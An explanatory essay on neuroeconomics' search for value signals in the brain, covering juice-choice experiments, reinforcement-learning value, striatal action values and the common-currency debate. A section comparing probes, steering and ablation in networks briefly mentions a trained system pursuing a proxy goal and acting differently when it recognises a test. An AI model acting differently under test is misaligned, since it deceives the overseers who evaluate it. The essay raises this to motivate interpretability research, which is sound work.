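# Lessons from neuroeconomics' search for value signals in the brain for reading value inside AI systems

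## What does it mean to find value in a brain or a network?

Neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, took shape in the late 1990s. It takes its models from economics and its methods from physiology and brain imaging. In a 1999 experiment, Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher had monkeys choose drops of juice by moving their eyes. They found signals in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, that rose and fell with the size and probability of the reward (recounted in Petracca, 2022, *The utility of goods or actions?*). Many more reports of such signals followed. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) lists so many regions with value-related activity, including the primary visual cortex, that it calls the result an embarrassment of riches.

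Researchers who study artificial neural networks have begun a similar search. They look inside a trained network for numbers that track how good an outcome or situation is, using tools closely resembling those of neuroscientists. In both fields, the result depends on how the researcher defines and measures "value".

### Measuring what an option is worth

Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular chooser. No instrument measures it directly, so experimenters infer it from choices. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) insist that these choices involve a trade-off between goods that differ in more than one respect. A monkey that takes three drops of juice over one drop of the same juice shows only that it wants more. If the juices also differ in flavour, the monkey has to trade flavour against amount, and its choices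 show how much of one juice it treats as equal in value to a drop of the other.

Suppose a monkey repeatedly chooses between one drop of grape juice and some number of drops of water. It chooses the juice over one or two drops of water, chooses the water when there are four or five drops, and splits its choices evenly when there are three. At this point of indifference, one drop of juice and three drops of water have equal subjective value. If value is proportional to amount and a drop of water is worth one unit, a drop of juice is worth three. We can then predict that the monkey will prefer two drops of juice (six units) to five drops of water (five units).

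That calculation depends on how value grows with amount. If the value of each drink instead grows with the square root of its amount, three drops of water are worth only about 1.7 times as much as one, and so the grape drop is too, although the monkey's choices are the same. Checking the exchange rate at larger amounts cannot distinguish the two rules, because the monkey would trade two grape drops for exactly six drops of water under either one. Experimenters need some other trade-off, such as one between a sure amount and a gamble, to learn how value grows with amount.

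Choices also have to be consistent before anyone can assign values to them. If a chooser takes A over B, B over C and C over A, no value function describes its choices. Even consistent choices are an imperfect measure of value. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that an animal may press the same button again out of habit, or favour whatever it looked at longest, and that its preferences may drift from trial to trial. The "value" that a neuroscientist compares with brain activity is therefore itself an estimate from a model of behaviour.

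### Three quantities under one name

The worth of a single outcome, such as the grape drop, is the first thing that "value" can mean. The second comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from reward. Reward here is a number that scores each outcome. A policy is the rule that gives the system's probability of each action in each situation, or "state". State value is the expected sum of future rewards from a state onward, given that the system follows its policy:

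V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A system can learn these values without waiting to see the whole future. At each step it compares what it expected with what it got plus what it now expects:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

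The quantity δ is the temporal-difference error, the usual formal version of a reward prediction error. The system adds a fraction of δ to V(current state), so the value rises when things turn out better than expected (positive δ) and falls when they turn out worse (negative δ).

Suppose a tone is followed by a light, then by juice with a reward of 10. The discount factor γ is 0.9, every value starts at zero, and the system corrects its estimates by half of each error. On the first trial, the move from tone to light produces no error because both values are still zero. The juice produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, which raises the light's value to 5. On the second trial, the move from tone to light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the tone's value to 2.25. The juice produces an error of 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, which raises the light's value to 7.5. After many trials, the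 light's value settles at 10 and the tone's at 9, and the errors vanish. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error when the juice was due is 0 − 10 = −10.

In this example, the step from tone to light delivers no reward, yet the tone has a state value of 9. A neuron that fires to the tone might carry that 9 or the remembered worth of the juice, which is a different quantity. Hayden and Niv say explicitly that their case against economic values concerns the worth of a single item, not the expected sum. A policy differs from both because it gives the probability of each action. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, uses the example of rock, paper, scissors, where the best policy gives each throw a probability of one third. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, each throw has an expected reward of zero against a random opponent. The probabilities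 in the policy are therefore not the values of the throws. Researchers dispute whether a good chooser also needs those values.

The third meaning is a utility function that an analyst fits to choices to summarise them. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 tackled a puzzle about a coin game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 dollar if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds half a dollar to the average prize, and since there is no limit to the number of tosses, the average is infinite. Yet people refuse to pay even 10 dollars to play. Bernoulli proposed that the subjective value of money grows with its logarithm. In the simplest version, which ignores the player's existing wealth, this makes the game worth 2 dollars. But Hayden and Niv note that a curve that flattens fast enough to explain this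 game fails to predict choices in other settings. An analyst can always fit a curve to a set of choices, so the fit does not show that anything inside the chooser follows the curve.

### "As if", or in the brain?

Many economists are content to say that people choose as if they were maximising something, and they test a theory of utility by whether it predicts those choices. In 1953 Milton Friedman compared people in a market to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry, though he hasn't. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) took this view furthest in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, arguing that economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so no finding about the brain can refute them. A commentary on Econlib (2006) accepted this reasoning, since a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complained that the two economists come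 close to winning the argument by definition.

*On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (Bernheim, 2008) provides a notation that makes the logic easier to see, simplified here. Let x be a person's circumstances, such as prices and income, z the person's brain activity, and y the choice. Circumstances produce brain activity, z = Z(x), and the two together produce the choice, y = Y(z, x). An economist wants only the overall relation between x and y, and can estimate it without looking at z. Many pairs of Z and Y give the same overall relation. If two theories of the brain imply the same choices, the economist has no reason to care which is right, and if they imply different choices, the economist can use choice data to decide between them. Bernheim shares many of these doubts but sees a gap in the argument, because the choice data that would settle a question sometimes do not exist.

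Most neuroeconomists make the stronger claim that value is a physical quantity, that some neurons carry it, and that the brain chooses by comparing these quantities. This raises questions that make no sense on the "as if" reading. For example, Petracca examines whether the brain attaches value to a peach or to the act of grasping it.

Sripada calls the economists' utility "preference-reflecting" and the neuroeconomists' value "preference-generating", and the two are tested by different evidence. Suppose people split evenly between two job candidates, A with the better personality and B with the better work ethic. When a third candidate much like A is added, A loses about half of its support while B keeps nearly all of its own. No fixed utility function allows this, so it is evidence against the economists' standard theory. In Sripada's view, it is not evidence against an internal value scale,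 because attention may shift between personality and work ethic while the chooser is still evaluating the candidates. When attention is on personality, A and the similar candidate share the gains. Conversely, perfectly consistent choices would fit the economists' theory but leave open whether the brain contains such a scale. Sripada defends the scale but treats it as an empirical hypothesis that could turn out false.

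### Recording from a brain

Three brain regions and one type of cell recur in this work. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies at the front underside of the brain, just behind the eye sockets, and many researchers have proposed that the brain computes value there. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is next to it, closer to the midline. Some papers treat the two as one region, although few nerve fibres connect them. The striatum, deep in the brain, takes part in learning and in selecting actions. It receives dense input from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which broadcast a reward prediction error, according to *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015).

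Neuroscientists have two main ways to record from these areas. In single-neuron recording, mostly done in monkeys and rodents, a fine electrode picks up the electrical spikes of individual cells, and the researcher counts spikes per second. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method in people, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. Each point in the image pools a very large number of cells, which can hide value signals. Some OFC neurons fire more as value rises and others fire less, so the two may partly cancel in an average. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai add that the fMRI signal from the central OFC is often weak or distorted, so failing to detect a value signal there is poor evidence that none exists. They also report that value signals tend to appear nearer the midline in human scans than in monkey recordings, a mismatch that nobody has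 fully explained.

Researchers can test whether a recorded neuron's firing rate changes with the subjective value inferred from choices. They can also decode value by fitting a statistical model that predicts it from the activity of many neurons at once. Both results are correlations, and Hayden and Niv list attention, planned actions and vigour among the things that rise along with value and could produce the same results.

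Researchers have to interfere with the activity to find out whether it matters for choice. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, passed electric current into the OFC and disrupted the comparison of values. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to silence part of the same region while mice chose between juices. The mice's rate of exchange between the juices then shifted erratically, and their choices became more variable.

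### The same tools in a network

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the input. For a language model, each position is a word. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to decode some variable from hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results.

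A two-number example shows how a probe relates to the two usual interventions, steering and ablation. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1) and the probe's weights are (2, −1). The probe's reading is then 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the hidden state. If the researcher adds the probe's own weights, the state becomes (5, 0) and the reading rises to 10. Ablation means removing part of the activity. Here the part along the probe's direction happens to equal (2, −1), and subtracting it leaves (1, 2), which gives a reading of 0. Both changes in the reading follow from the arithmetic, whatever the network does next, so the researcher has to watch the output to learn whether the network uses that direction.

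| In a network | Nearest counterpart in a brain | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Firing rates of recorded neurons | The researcher can read every number in a network, but only a small sample of a brain's neurons |
| Probe | Decoder fitted to firing rates or scans | The mathematics is the same |
| Steering | Electrical stimulation | Current excites whatever cells lie near the electrode, while a steering vector shifts an exact combination of numbers |
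| Ablation | Lesion, or silencing cells with light | The researcher can undo an ablation and run the identical input again |

The main reason to look for value in a network is that it might show what a trained system pursues before the system's behaviour does. In reinforcement learning, the training program computes a number called the reward and adjusts the network to increase it. But the network may come to track something that merely coincided with reward during training. For example, if a game rewards reaching a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level, a network that heads for the coin and a network that heads for the right-hand end will play identically throughout training.

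In a game, a researcher can move the coin and watch what the system does. Reading the network's internals becomes worth the effort when the situation that would reveal what the system values is dangerous or expensive to stage, or when the system might act differently if it recognised a test. In these cases, the choices that would settle the question are not available, which is the gap Bernheim saw in the economists' argument.

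## How was value read from the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum?

Neuroscientists began with choices that are inexpensive and safe to stage. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) track the subjective value of a juice. WashU Medicine calls this the first concrete evidence that a brain computes the values Bernoulli and other eighteenth-century writers had supposed. The experiment was influential in large part because the OFC signals, unlike the parietal signals Platt and Glimcher had found earlier, were not mixed with activity related to eye movements.

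### Juices, choices and three groups of cells

The monkey looked at the centre of a screen while two offers appeared, one on the left and one on the right. Each offer was shown as symbols whose colour indicated the type of juice and whose number indicated the amount. After a delay, the monkey moved its eyes to one offer and received that juice. The experimenters varied the amounts from trial to trial and swapped which juice appeared on which side.

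A monkey's choices become noisy near the point of indifference, so researchers find that point by fitting an S-shaped curve. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, a study of mice doing a version of the same task, estimates three numbers from such a curve. The relative value, ρ, is the ratio of amounts at which the animal is indifferent. The choice accuracy, η, measures how steeply the curve rises, and the side bias measures any general preference for left or right. Without the side bias, the curve can take this form:

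P(choose B) = r^η / (r^η + ρ^η)

Here A is the preferred juice, and r is the number of drops of B offered for each drop of A. Suppose ρ is 3. When r is also 3, an animal chooses B half the time, whatever its η is. An animal with an η of 5 chooses B on 81% of trials when r is 4 and on 12% when r is 2. For an animal with an η of 1, the figures are 57% and 40%. Both animals value the juices at the same rate of exchange, but the second chooses much less consistently.

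Once ρ is known, the researcher can give every offer a value in a single unit and test which quantity a neuron follows. The test is a regression, which fits a straight line, firing rate = a + b × (some variable), and measures how closely the data lie along it. Many variables rise and fall together, so it can be hard to tell which one a neuron follows. The table shows how well-chosen offers separate them, with a drop of grape juice again worth three drops of water.

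| Offer | Value of the grape juice | Value of the water | Likely choice | Value of the chosen drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 water | 3 | 2 | grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 6 water | 3 | 6 | water | 6 |
| 2 grape or 2 water | 6 | 2 | grape | 6 |
| 2 grape or 8 water | 6 | 8 | water | 8 |

A cell that tracks the value of the grape juice on offer should fire equally for "1 grape or 2 water" and "1 grape or 6 water", even though the monkey chooses grape in the first case and water in the second. A cell that tracks the value of the chosen drink should fire equally for "1 grape or 6 water" and "2 grape or 2 water", even though the monkey chooses water in the first case and grape in the second.

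Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found two types of value cell. "Offer value" cells followed the value of one particular juice, and "chosen value" cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey took. A third group, "taste" or "chosen juice" cells, fired at one rate when the monkey chose one juice and at another when it chose the other, regardless of amount. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, these variables explained the population's activity significantly better than many alternatives, including the value of the rejected juice, the difference between the two values and their total.

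Offer value cells carry the input the brain would need to choose by comparing values. Chosen juice cells carry the result of the choice, but no information about how much the juice is worth. Chosen value cells are harder to place. The value of the chosen juice depends on which juice the monkey chooses, so these cells' activity must at least partly reflect the decision and cannot be purely an input to it.

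### Goods or movements?

Suppose a neuron fires more before a leftward eye movement when the left-hand reward is larger. It might carry the value of the reward, or it might help prepare the movement, which an animal does more vigorously for a larger reward. To distinguish these possibilities, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared trials with the same juices in the same amounts but on opposite sides. An offer value cell for apple juice fired the same whether the apple juice was on the left or the right, and a chosen value cell fired the same whether the monkey had to look left or right to get its drink.

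This result ruled out preparation for a particular movement as the source of the signal. It also supported the theory that the brain first chooses between goods and only then works out which movement will obtain the chosen one. On the rival view, the brain attaches values to the movements themselves and the movements compete.

Later recordings in monkeys largely agree. *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* tested eye movements to 81 locations and found OFC neurons insensitive to the direction and size of the movement. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* recorded 786 OFC neurons from two monkeys choosing between options that differed in juice type, amount and the cost of the action needed. Responses typically did not depend on where an offer appeared. Some cells attached value to a type of juice, but others attached it to "the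 high-cost option" or "the low-cost option", regardless of the juice. This result, which the researchers had not expected, suggests that the "good" to which a neuron attaches value can be a category that the task makes useful, rather than a commodity such as apple juice.

Some findings point the other way. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss an experiment by Tsujimoto and colleagues in which monkeys had to look at the same target as on the previous trial or switch to the other one. At the end of each trial, OFC activity differed according to which target the monkey had selected. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that only location distinguished the two targets, so a neuron that encoded the target's identity would behave like one that encoded its position. The reply is fair, but it means that experiments of this kind cannot test their theory. Only tasks in which an option's location can vary independently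 of its identity, as in the juice experiment, can do so.

How cells encode value also depends on the species. Kuwabara and colleagues found cells in mice that encoded the value of each option, the chosen value and the outcome of the choice, much as in monkeys, but the mouse cells represented the options by their location. A theory of choice between goods based on monkey OFC may therefore not describe how a mouse chooses, even if researchers find "value" in both with the same regression.

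### Following a single decision

The juice experiment averaged each cell's firing over many trials, which hides what happens during a single decision. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis (2016), in *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from many OFC sites at once to follow individual choices. Monkeys learned to associate pictures with four levels of reward. Rich and Wallis trained a decoder on trials with a single picture, where it was clear which value the monkey was evaluating, and then applied it to brief, successive slices of trials with two pictures.

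During a single choice, the decoded value alternated between the levels of the two pictures on offer, as if the OFC evaluated first one option and then the other. The decoder found much less evidence for the two levels that were not on offer. This comparison matters because the decoder always outputs one of four levels, so noise alone would also make its output jump around. Monkeys decided quickly when the activity strongly represented the option they went on to choose, and slowly when it also represented the other option for part of the time.

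That relation to decision time makes the result more persuasive than decoding accuracy alone would, because Rich and Wallis did not train the decoder on decision times. But the relation is still a correlation, and shifts in the monkey's attention between the pictures could produce the same alternation and delay even if another region made the decision.

Decoding from many cells also matters because individual cells are often poor measures of value. *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* used gambles to measure how value grows with amount. The monkeys chose among rewards that varied in both size and probability. The experiment relied on the continuity axiom of economics, which says that for any three rewards ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as attractive as getting the middle one for certain.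 If a monkey's choices obey this axiom, the probability of the best reward in that gamble measures where the middle reward's value lies between the other two. Single OFC neurons varied widely in how they responded to size and probability, but the population gave a reliable reading of subjective value.

### The values of actions in the striatum

A reinforcement-learning system can also learn a value for each action, usually written Q, and tend to choose actions with higher Q. The striatum was a natural place to look for these values because it receives dense dopamine input.

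In *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum* (Samejima et al., 2005), two monkeys held a handle still for a second and then turned it left or right. Each turn brought either a large drink of water (0.2 ml) or a small one (0.07 ml). The chance of the large drink for each direction stayed fixed for a block of 30 to 150 trials and then changed without a signal, so the monkeys had to learn it by trial and error. In a "90-50" block, a left turn brought the large drink 90% of the time and a right turn 50%. The other blocks were 50-90, 50-10, 10-50 and 50-50.

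The experimenters picked these numbers to separate the value of an action from the choice of it. A monkey should prefer left in both the 90-50 and the 50-10 blocks, but the value of turning left is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. It should make opposite choices in the 90-50 and 10-50 blocks, but the value of turning right is 0.5 in both. While the monkey held the handle still, one neuron fired more in 90-50 blocks than in 10-50 blocks. Its firing did not differ between 50-10 and 50-90 blocks, where the monkey's preferred turns are opposite but the value of turning left is the same. The neuron's firing therefore appeared to depend on the value of turning left rather than on the turn the monkey was about to make.

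Samejima and colleagues recorded 504 striatal neurons and analysed the 142 that were active enough during this waiting period. Their regression sorted these cells as follows:

| What the firing rate followed | Neurons | Share of 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of turning left only | 24 | 17% |
| Value of turning right only | 31 | 22% |
| Difference between the two values | 16 | 11% |
| Value regardless of action | 1 | under 1% |
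| Only the movement, such as the choice or its speed | 18 | 13% |

Of the 55 neurons whose firing tracked the value of a single action, 12 also varied their firing with the monkey's choice or the timing of its movement. Excluding those 12 leaves 43 "pure" action-value neurons, or 30% of the sample. The paper's summary gives the share as more than one-third, which fits the 55 neurons better than the 43.

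Samejima and colleagues also fitted a reinforcement-learning model to each monkey's past choices and rewards. The model's values predicted the next choice, and the firing of some neurons followed those values from trial to trial. If every trial were an independent sample, a 5% threshold would produce only about seven false positives for each action among 142 neurons. Later researchers disputed the assumption of independence, because learned values and firing rates both change slowly.

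Striatal activity also changes over the course of a decision. *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* showed monkeys one offer and then another. While the second offer was on the screen, neurons in the lower part of the striatum responded to the two values in opposite directions, so a cell that fired more for a valuable first offer fired less for a valuable second one, as would be expected if the cell were involved in subtracting one value from the other. The neurons then began to track the value of the chosen offer but not the rejected one. This later signal is ambiguous because the chosen offer's value correlated strongly with the reward the monkey was about to receive, and the neurons responded more strongly to that reward than to anything else.

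### Delayed money and snacks in the human brain

Brain scans allowed researchers to ask the same question about goods that people choose in ordinary life. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher offered people 20 dollars at once or a larger sum later. People differ greatly in how much a delay puts them off, and a common formula for this is

subjective value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where a larger k means more impatience. With the delay in days and k at 0.01, 40 dollars in 100 days is worth 40 / 2 = 20 dollars now. For someone with a k of 0.04, it is worth 40 / 5 = 8 dollars. The two people see the same offer, so a brain signal that follows only the sum or the date should look the same in both. One that follows subjective value should differ.

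Kable and Glimcher estimated each person's discount rate, k, from their choices and found that activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, followed that person's own discounted values. They scanned only ten people, according to a table in *Neural Correlates of Time Versus Money in Product Evaluation*. The small sample is less worrying than it would be in a study comparing two groups, because they compared each person's brain activity with that same person's values.

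A region whose activity correlates with discounted value may not represent discounted value itself. Discounted value is the worth of the sum if paid now, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with delay, so a region that followed only one of these would still correlate with the product. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* notes that Kable and Glimcher did not try to separate the parts, and describes a later experiment by Pine and colleagues that did. They removed the overlap between the product and its two parts before comparing all three with brain activity. The product correlated with activity in the upper striatum and in a region that includes part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But other areas followed the sum or the delay, and in one part of the upper striatum all three had independent correlations.

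Researchers now often choose these regions before they look at the data. For example, *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* tested for discounted value in parts of the striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex identified in an earlier meta-analysis. This avoids a common error in brain imaging, where a researcher searches thousands of points for the strongest correlation and then reports its strength as if the location had been chosen in advance.

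Hilke Plassmann, John O'Doherty and Antonio Rangel (2007) measured value with an auction in which hungry people bid for snacks while lying in a scanner. After each bid, a random draw sets a price. A bidder whose bid is at least that price buys the snack at the drawn price, and otherwise pays and gets nothing. Suppose a snack is worth 60 cents to someone. If she bids 100 and the price is 80, she pays 20 cents more than the snack is worth to her. If she bids 40 and the price is 50, she misses the chance to buy it for 10 cents less than it is worth to her. Her best bid is 60, so her bid reveals how much she values the snack.

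On some trials, the experimenters told people what to bid. These trials had the same pictures and button presses, but people had no reason to work out what the snack was worth. Activity in the medial OFC rose with willingness to pay when people set their own bids, but not in the same way when they followed instructions. The signal is therefore unlikely to have come from seeing appetising food or entering a large number.

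Plassmann and colleagues placed their result in the orbitofrontal cortex. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* assigns the same result to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It links the orbitofrontal cortex with value on a continuous scale and the ventromedial region with choosing between stimuli, so the label given to the region affects which theory the finding supports.

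### Electrodes in the human brain

Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, asked 20 such patients to bid from 0 to 200 New Taiwan dollars (about 7 US dollars) for snacks under the same auction rules. Together, the patients had 166 electrode contacts in the OFC. At each contact, the researchers measured the strength of electrical fluctuations between 80 and 150 cycles per second, which reflect the combined activity of many nearby neurons. These recordings are far faster than fMRI but coarser than single-cell recordings.

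At many contacts, this activity was stronger when the patient bid more. Only about 30% of sites across the regions that Shih and colleagues examined carried a significant value signal, and those sites were scattered among sites without one. Researchers see similar patchiness in monkeys, and it is another reason why averaging over a whole region can hide the signal. Across the group, response time was not significantly related to the size of the bid, which is evidence against the signal reflecting hesitation.

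Patients also tended to bid higher for a snack when they had just made a high bid, although the snacks came in random order. The effect was significant in 10 of the 20 patients, and 25 of 35 healthy volunteers showed the same tendency. The bid from two trials earlier had no significant effect, which makes a slow change in hunger or mood a less likely explanation. In the OFC, activity at some contacts varied with the current bid, at others with the previous bid, and at only a few with both. A decoder trained on all of this activity could therefore pick up the value of the previous snack.

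### Four regions in one task

*Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* compared prefrontal and striatal neurons in two monkeys doing the same task. The recordings covered two areas of the frontal lobe, the anterior cingulate cortex (240 neurons) and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (187), and two parts of the striatum, the caudate (115) and the putamen (119).

The task separates two ways of working out the value of an action. A monkey first chose between pictures A and B. Each usually led to its own second stage, but in 30% of trials it led to the other picture's stage. There the monkey chose again and received a high, medium or low reward. Suppose it picks A, lands by chance in the stage that usually follows B, and gets a high reward. A "model-free" learner repeats what it did before the reward, so it picks A again. A "model-based" learner uses its knowledge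 of the task to pick B, which leads to the rewarding stage more often. The monkeys used both strategies but relied more on the model-based one.

Neurons in all four regions responded to reward, most strongly in the anterior cingulate. On average, striatal neurons fired more for a high reward, from about 160 to 190 milliseconds after the monkey saw the outcome, while anterior cingulate neurons fired less, and only from about 410 milliseconds. Striatal neurons also fired less when the previous trial's reward had been high. This pattern resembles a reward prediction error, because animals base their expectations on past rewards. A strong reward signal in a region can therefore reflect surprise more than the value of an option.

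Activity in all four regions also followed the model-based value of the first choice, and in the anterior cingulate and caudate it did so more than half a second before the pictures appeared. When a choice led to the unexpected stage, the caudate's value signals for the two options reversed. A cell that responded only to the picture or to the last reward would not be expected to do this, so the reversal is some of the better evidence that the signal uses knowledge of the task.

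The researchers added terms to their regression to account for slow drift in firing. They then compared each neuron's activity with events from a different session, where any relation would be spurious, and found no significant encoding.

With such controls, these experiments show that researchers can decode value from the OFC and the striatum while an animal or a person makes choices of this kind. The same methods also find it in the anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and Shih and colleagues found it in the hippocampus and insula. Successful decoding therefore does not identify where the brain computes value.

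## Are different goods weighed on one internal scale?

Suppose one group of neurons tracks the value of apple juice and another tracks the value of money. The brain can use these signals to choose between juice and money only if it can convert them to the same unit. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain compares goods of every kind on a single internal scale. Hayden and Niv, who doubt this hypothesis, say it requires each option to have a single value, on the same scale for food, water or free time, that doesn't depend on what else is on offer.

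### What a single scale would imply

A single internal scale would make choices transitive. Apart from occasional mistakes, a chooser who picks the option with the higher value would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

It would also make values independent of the menu, so that B is worth the same whether the alternative is A or C. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain that menu-independent values guarantee transitive choices, because values can explain choices that run in a circle only if some option's value changes with the alternative. Transitive choices are only weak evidence of menu-independent values, however, because an option's value might shift with the menu but never far enough to produce a circle.

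Finally, values on one scale can be added. If a snack is worth 2 and a pen is worth 3, the two together should be worth 5, provided that neither affects the other's worth. Some goods do affect each other. A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a tenth scoop of ice cream adds less than the first. A bundle can differ in value from the sum of its parts even if a common scale exists, so a fair test needs a bundle whose value the experimenter knows in advance.

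### Snacks, trinkets and money

Much of the support for the hypothesis comes from brain scans of people choosing among different kinds of goods. In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, Chib and colleagues (2009) scanned people making real purchasing decisions. According to a review, *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked willingness to pay for snacks, trinkets and money alike.

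Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher, whose 2012 review argued for a neural common currency, had found something similar when people chose between food and money. Activity tracked value only for money in the posterior cingulate cortex and only for food in parts of the hypothalamus, but it tracked value for both in an area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This suggests that separate regions represent the value of each kind of good and that their signals then converge. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis consistent with this. Several regions were active during valuation in general, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value for each type of reward taken separately.

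Shared location is weaker evidence for a common scale than it may appear. A single point in a brain scan could contain some cells that respond only to food and others that respond only to money. *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards* found that juice and money signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex overlapped only partially. Even complete overlap would not show that the signals use the same scale. If a snack worth one dollar raised activity half as much as a dollar bill did, the region would follow the value of both goods, but on different scales.

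Recordings from single neurons avoid the pooling problem. The best candidates for a common scale are the "chosen value" cells of the juice experiment. In one example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007), these cells fire at the same rate whether a monkey chooses six units of apple juice or two units of grape juice. But they partly reflect the decision itself, and the "offer value" cells that could supply the decision's input each track only one juice.

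Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also describe an experiment by Watson and Platt with goods that serve different needs. Male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC neurons tracked the value implied by that trade. In rodents, however, separate OFC cells encoded the amount of food and the delay before it arrived, which gives no sign that the region combines the two into one number.

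### Equal bundles of milkshake

A stricter approach varies what an option contains while holding its value constant. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021) did this with bundles of two milkshakes, one fatty and one sugary. The researchers started with sugary milkshake alone, then added some fatty milkshake and found how much of the sugary one each person would give up in return. For example, someone might find 5 ml of the sugary milkshake as good as 3 ml of it mixed with 1 ml of the fatty one. Bundles that a person finds equally good lie on one "indifference curve". Each of the 24 participants made 504 choices, which yielded three curves with five bundles on each.

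In the scanner, people saw one bundle at a time and did not choose. Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and part of the OFC rose from one curve to the next but did not differ significantly among the five bundles on a curve. These areas also responded more to the preferred bundle when it contained less of one milkshake, so their activity did not simply track the amount of that milkshake.

The method made a flat response along each curve more likely because it excluded points in the brain where activity rose with the amount of either milkshake along a curve. The researchers then measured each person's brain activity at locations chosen without that person's data, and again found no significant difference. But with 24 people, the study could have missed a real difference.

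Every curve included one bundle with only the sugary milkshake, so the experiment compared a single good with mixtures of equal value. The signals looked alike, which comes close to testing whether the brain can combine two goods into one number. It leaves open whether individual neurons combine them, because different cells could respond to each milkshake and their responses could add up to similar totals within a point of the scan.

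Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded single neurons in that region while monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, they lost interest in one faster than in the other. The neurons' responses followed these changes in value, which would not have happened if the neurons responded only to the physical contents of a bundle.

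### Does an option's value depend on the alternative?

The earliest evidence of value coding in the OFC also included a result that conflicts with a fixed scale. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz gave monkeys rewards in pairs. As Hayden and Niv recount, neurons responded weakly to reward B when the other reward was the preferred A, and strongly to B when the other was the less attractive C. On a fixed scale, B should have produced the same response both times. Hayden and Niv conclude that the neurons encoded a relative preference, "better" or "worse". If so, the signal would already contain the result of a comparison and could not be the input to that comparison.

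Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, reported the opposite. Their monkeys chose among three juices, offered two at a time in varying amounts. The activity of cells that encoded the value of juice B did not depend on whether the alternative was A or C.

Range adaptation may reconcile the two findings. Like cells in the visual system, value cells adjust their sensitivity to the range of values they have recently encountered. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarised the relation in a formula:

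firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V / ΔV

Here c₀ is the firing rate for an offer worth nothing, V is the value on offer, ΔV is the range of values in the current setting, and Δ is the range of firing rates available to the cell. Suppose c₀ is 5 spikes per second, Δ is 20, and rewards A, B and C are worth 6, 3 and 1. In a block of trials with only A and B, values range up to 6, so B evokes 5 + 20 × 3/6 = 15 spikes per second. In a block with only B and C, values range up to 3, so B evokes 5 + 20 × 3/3 = 25. The response to B rises although B's value has not changed, as Tremblay and Schultz found. If the experimenter instead mixes all the pairs in one block, the range stays at 6 and B evokes 15 spikes per second whichever reward it is paired with.

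The designs fit this explanation, since Tremblay and Schultz presented their pairs in separate blocks and Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed theirs. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that cells begin to adapt within a trial but seem to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adapt fully. In experiments that vary the amount of juice, firing rates rise roughly linearly with the amount. This also favours range adaptation over a code for "better" and "worse", which would have only two levels.

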